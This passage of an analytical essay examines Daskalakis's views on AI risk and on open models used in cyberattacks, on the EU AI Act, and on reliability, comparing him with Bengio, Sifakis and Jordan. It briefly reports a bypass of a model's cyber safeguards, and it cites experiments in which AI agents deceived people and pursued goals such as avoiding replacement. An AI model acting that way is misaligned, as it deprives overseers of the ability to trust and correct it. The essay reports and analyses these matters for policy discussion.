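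Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* supports the premise, stating that open models are enough for attacks of this kind. Kaspersky sells security software and so has a commercial reason to stress the threat, but Daskalakis makes the same point without that interest.

He concludes only that a slowdown is not enough. It could still delay stronger models, and whether that helps depends on how open models improve. In late 2026 the best open models are some months behind the best closed ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the gap is six months and the leading companies delay their next model by three. If the developers of open models depend on the leaders, for example by training on the output of their systems, attackers will get the new abilities about three months later than otherwise. Defenders can use that time to repair software.

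If the developers of open models make progress independently, attackers will get the same abilities on the original date. Defenders with access to the closed model will then have had it for three months instead of six, so the slowdown will have halved their head start. The real situation is probably somewhere between these cases.

Daskalakis's objection also applies to a narrower plan than the one Amodei now proposes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined legislation for all frontier laboratories, with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. Such a law would cover more than two companies, though an American law would have little power over Chinese developers, who make the best open models. Amodei also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The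 wait addresses a different danger, the speed at which AI could improve AI, so the open models attackers already have are not a reason to reject it.

### Defending against attacks

If nobody can take the tools away from attackers, the alternative is to protect their targets. Ζαφειροπούλου reports the need for stronger defences under a separate subheading. The automatic summary on HuffPost Greece's page adds that Daskalakis wants people to use AI to build defences, because the spread of powerful models makes it impossible to fully restrict their development. Neither statement is a direct quotation, but the idea follows from his argument.

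Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill whether one wants to repair it or exploit it. The defender can see the source code and look for flaws before releasing the program. But an attacker needs only one flaw it can still exploit, while the defender has to find the flaws, repair them without breaking anything, and get users to install the repairs. Installing repairs is especially slow for cars and industrial equipment, so adding AI to these systems is a greater concern.

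Safeguards can also hinder defenders, as in the Hugging Face case. Fortune (2026) reports that the company turned to a Chinese open model to fend off the attack after safeguards on American models interfered with its defence. Someone who analyses malicious code to stop it may have to ask the same questions as someone who wants to use it, and a safeguard based only on the request cannot reliably tell them apart. Daskalakis presents open models mainly as a danger, but in his own example one of them helped the victim. Companies could reduce defenders' dependence on open models by checking their identities and giving them access to closed models with fewer restrictions.

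David Sacks, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, drew a bolder conclusion from the same facts. According to Fortune, he cited the case to argue against limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models will do. In June the administration had used export controls to block distribution of two Anthropic models, after reports that someone had bypassed one model's safeguards on cyber tasks. Sacks's argument assumes that American models would give attackers nothing beyond what Chinese models already offer. If the American models are stronger, limits on them still matter.

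### What he has said about regulation

Daskalakis's views on regulation are much less clear than his views on safeguards. An automatic summary on HuffPost Greece's page says that he considers strict safeguards and "regulatory frameworks" necessary, but the page warns that such summaries may contain inaccuracies. Skai.gr's introduction mentions only strict safeguards. In the long answer that TyposThes quotes, he wants safeguards built into the models themselves. A government could require companies to build these, but his support for them doesn't show that he wants a law. The summary is therefore poor evidence that he called for strict regulation.

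He also appears not to have clearly endorsed or rejected the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, in any published remark, though he may have discussed it in Greek interviews or lectures. His committee's report offers only indirect evidence of his view. It recommends regulatory sandboxes, and the Act requires member states to provide for at least one. The committee's proposed safe harbours may go further than the Act. Under the Act, a company that follows the authorities' guidance in a sandbox in good faith escapes fines but remains liable for damage to other people. The safe harbours could conflict with the Act if they covered such damage.

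### How the AI Act works

The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. High-risk uses, such as selecting job applicants or deciding who qualifies for public benefits, are legal, but providers must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. For chatbots and deepfakes, the main duty is to tell people they are dealing with AI. Most other uses carry few obligations or none.

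This design is consistent with Daskalakis's view that the risk from a model depends on how it is used. It does not require the certification he considers unattainable. A high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and for many uses the provider assesses its own compliance. A system can satisfy these rules and still fail unpredictably.

A language model has no single use, so the Act also has rules for general-purpose models. Their makers must document them, and makers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show compliance, lists four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. European rules therefore already treat the danger that Daskalakis calls hypothetical as a risk to assess. Open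 models are exempt from some of the documentation duties, but the most powerful ones still fall under the rules on systemic risk.

The Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. In 2026, EU lawmakers postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The European Commission had proposed the delay because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late.

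| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Main transparency duties, and the Commission's power to fine makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and public benefits | 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts | 2 August 2028, postponed from August 2027 |

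The Act applies directly in Greece, but each country has to set penalties and name the authorities that enforce it. ENIKOS's *AI Act στην Ελλάδα* (2026) presented the Greek framework in July and quoted the digital governance minister, Dimitris Papastergiou, as saying that the debate about AI is primarily about trust. In the same month, Sofokleousin.gr reported on the preparations of the government's Special Secretary for AI. That office fits the committee's call for central units for data and AI strategy, but this doesn't prove that the government acted on the committee's advice.

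### Research and public services

In his reported remarks, Daskalakis has said more about what governments should build than what they should forbid. In June 2026, according to iefimerida.gr, he urged Greece to move from digitisation to AI through research and "smart" services. While digitisation puts a paper form online, a smart service might work out which form a person needs, fill in information the state already holds and point out a missing document.

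The case for public research is strongest where companies have little reason to do the work. Greek has far fewer speakers than English, so a company gains less by improving its model in Greek. Methods for testing a model or isolating an agent are useful to everyone, including competitors who did not pay for them. Daskalakis is not a neutral judge of how much Greece should spend on AI research, though that does not make his case wrong. He co-founded Archimedes, an AI research unit in Athens, with money from the EU's post-pandemic recovery fund. That fund closes at the end of 2026, so Greek institutes that have relied on it need another source of money.

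Daskalakis wants to use AI in public services, but he also doubts its reliability. Greece's government portal already has an AI assistant, mAigov. If it sends someone to the wrong form, the person loses a few hours, whereas a system that wrongly rejects an application for a disability benefit could leave someone without an income. By his reasoning, the state should start with low-risk tasks such as directing people to forms, and keep officials responsible for decisions such as who receives benefits.

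Because of the postponement, the Act's high-risk rules will not cover decisions about benefits until December 2027. A 2022 Greek law already requires public bodies to assess an AI system's impact before using it for decisions that affect people's rights, and EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions.

### Bengio, Sifakis and Jordan on loss of control

Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is far more worried about loss of control than Daskalakis. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) warn that losing control of AI could be irreversible. They point to experiments in which AI agents deceived people or pursued goals nobody had given them, such as avoiding replacement.

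The two men disagree less about the present than this suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, concluded in February that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed for a loss of control, though they were improving in relevant areas. That is close to Daskalakis's "still hypothetical". But Bengio thinks early signs in experiments are reason enough to change course now, because people might not get a second chance. In his quoted remarks, Daskalakis emphasizes dangers that have already appeared.

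Joseph Sifakis, a Greek-born computer scientist who has spent most of his career in Grenoble, asks which decisions people should hand over. In *Can We Trust Autonomous Systems?* (2019) he compares how trustworthy a system can be at a task with how critical the task is. On this view, people can rely on a simple automated system if it is trustworthy enough for the task. This is very similar to Daskalakis's argument about use, but it does not answer Bengio's question of whether people could take control back from a system that resisted.

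In *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (2025), Michael I. Jordan, a statistician and computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, objects to the usual goal of human-like intelligence because much of human intelligence is social and cultural. He wants researchers to study whole systems of people and computers, with their different interests and information. The paper proposes a different kind of engineering, so it would be misleading to use it as an estimate of how likely loss of control is.

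### Can anyone make AI reliable?

Sifakis's answer is the most directly comparable with Daskalakis's. He shared the 2007 Turing Award for model checking, a method in which a program searches all the states a system can reach for one that breaks a rule. It works for many circuits and control programs, but a large neural network has no description that is as easy to analyze. In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (2023), Sifakis and David Harel argue that systems that learn an entire task from data are not trustworthy enough. They recommend combining learned components with conventional ones and checking the system while it runs.

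Sifakis has also shown how testing can achieve more than random trials. In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), Changwen Li, Sifakis and colleagues tested four autopilots in simulated situations that were dangerous but still allowed a safe response. They found major defects in all four. If a car can cross safely when an oncoming vehicle is 50 metres away, it should also manage at 80 metres, so one hard test can replace many easier ones. In 2025 they extended the method to autopilots that rely on neural networks for the whole driving task, where such consistent behaviour is less safe to assume.

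Requests to a language model can't be ranked by difficulty in a similar way. A model that refuses a blunt request for a weapon design may still answer a disguised one. Sifakis's method is therefore promising for robots and cars with well-defined tasks, but it does little to resolve Daskalakis's doubt about general language models.

Bengio proposes building a different kind of system, a "Scientist AI" that would develop theories to explain its observations and use them to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, without pursuing goals of its own. Engineers could use it to check an AI agent's proposed actions and block any that it estimated were too likely to cause harm. Daskalakis's doubt about certification concerns generative systems, so Bengio could share it and still pursue this design. But the Scientist AI would itself have to learn from data, and someone would have to show that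 its estimates are reliable in unfamiliar situations.

Jordan's statistical work offers a different guarantee, which covers the conclusions drawn from predictions even when the predictions themselves are unreliable. In 2023 he and his colleagues published a method for this called prediction-powered inference. Suppose a ministry wants to know how many of 100,000 applications are incomplete, and an AI system marks 20% of them. Officials check 500 at random and find that the system wrongly marked 4% of the 500 as incomplete and missed another 1% that were. The system therefore overstated the share by about 3 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 17%. Its margin of error is about 2 points, compared with more than 3 if the officials had used only their 500 checks.

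The ministry needs only a properly random sample to get a sound estimate, and does not have to certify the system. But the guarantee covers the overall share, not any single application, so it would not help against a model that gives one person instructions for a weapon.

### What governments should do

Bengio wants the strongest government action of the four. In October 2025 he signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports developing it. He also chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

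Daskalakis's point about open models complicates such a ban, since one developer outside it could release a model to everyone. It also supports acting early and internationally, because governments can't recall a model after its release. Bengio's 2026 safety report makes the same point about open models, and doesn't settle whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. If attackers gain more, the defences Daskalakis recommends may not be enough on their own either.

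Sifakis wants regulators to use technical as well as ethical criteria when they decide which tasks a machine may perform. This could make Daskalakis's advice to judge a system by its use more precise, provided regulators have engineers who can assess the evidence. Jordan concentrates on designing markets and incentives that aim at social welfare from the start. Daskalakis has also worked between computer science and economics, but his public advice to governments has been more conventional and is mostly about what they should fund.
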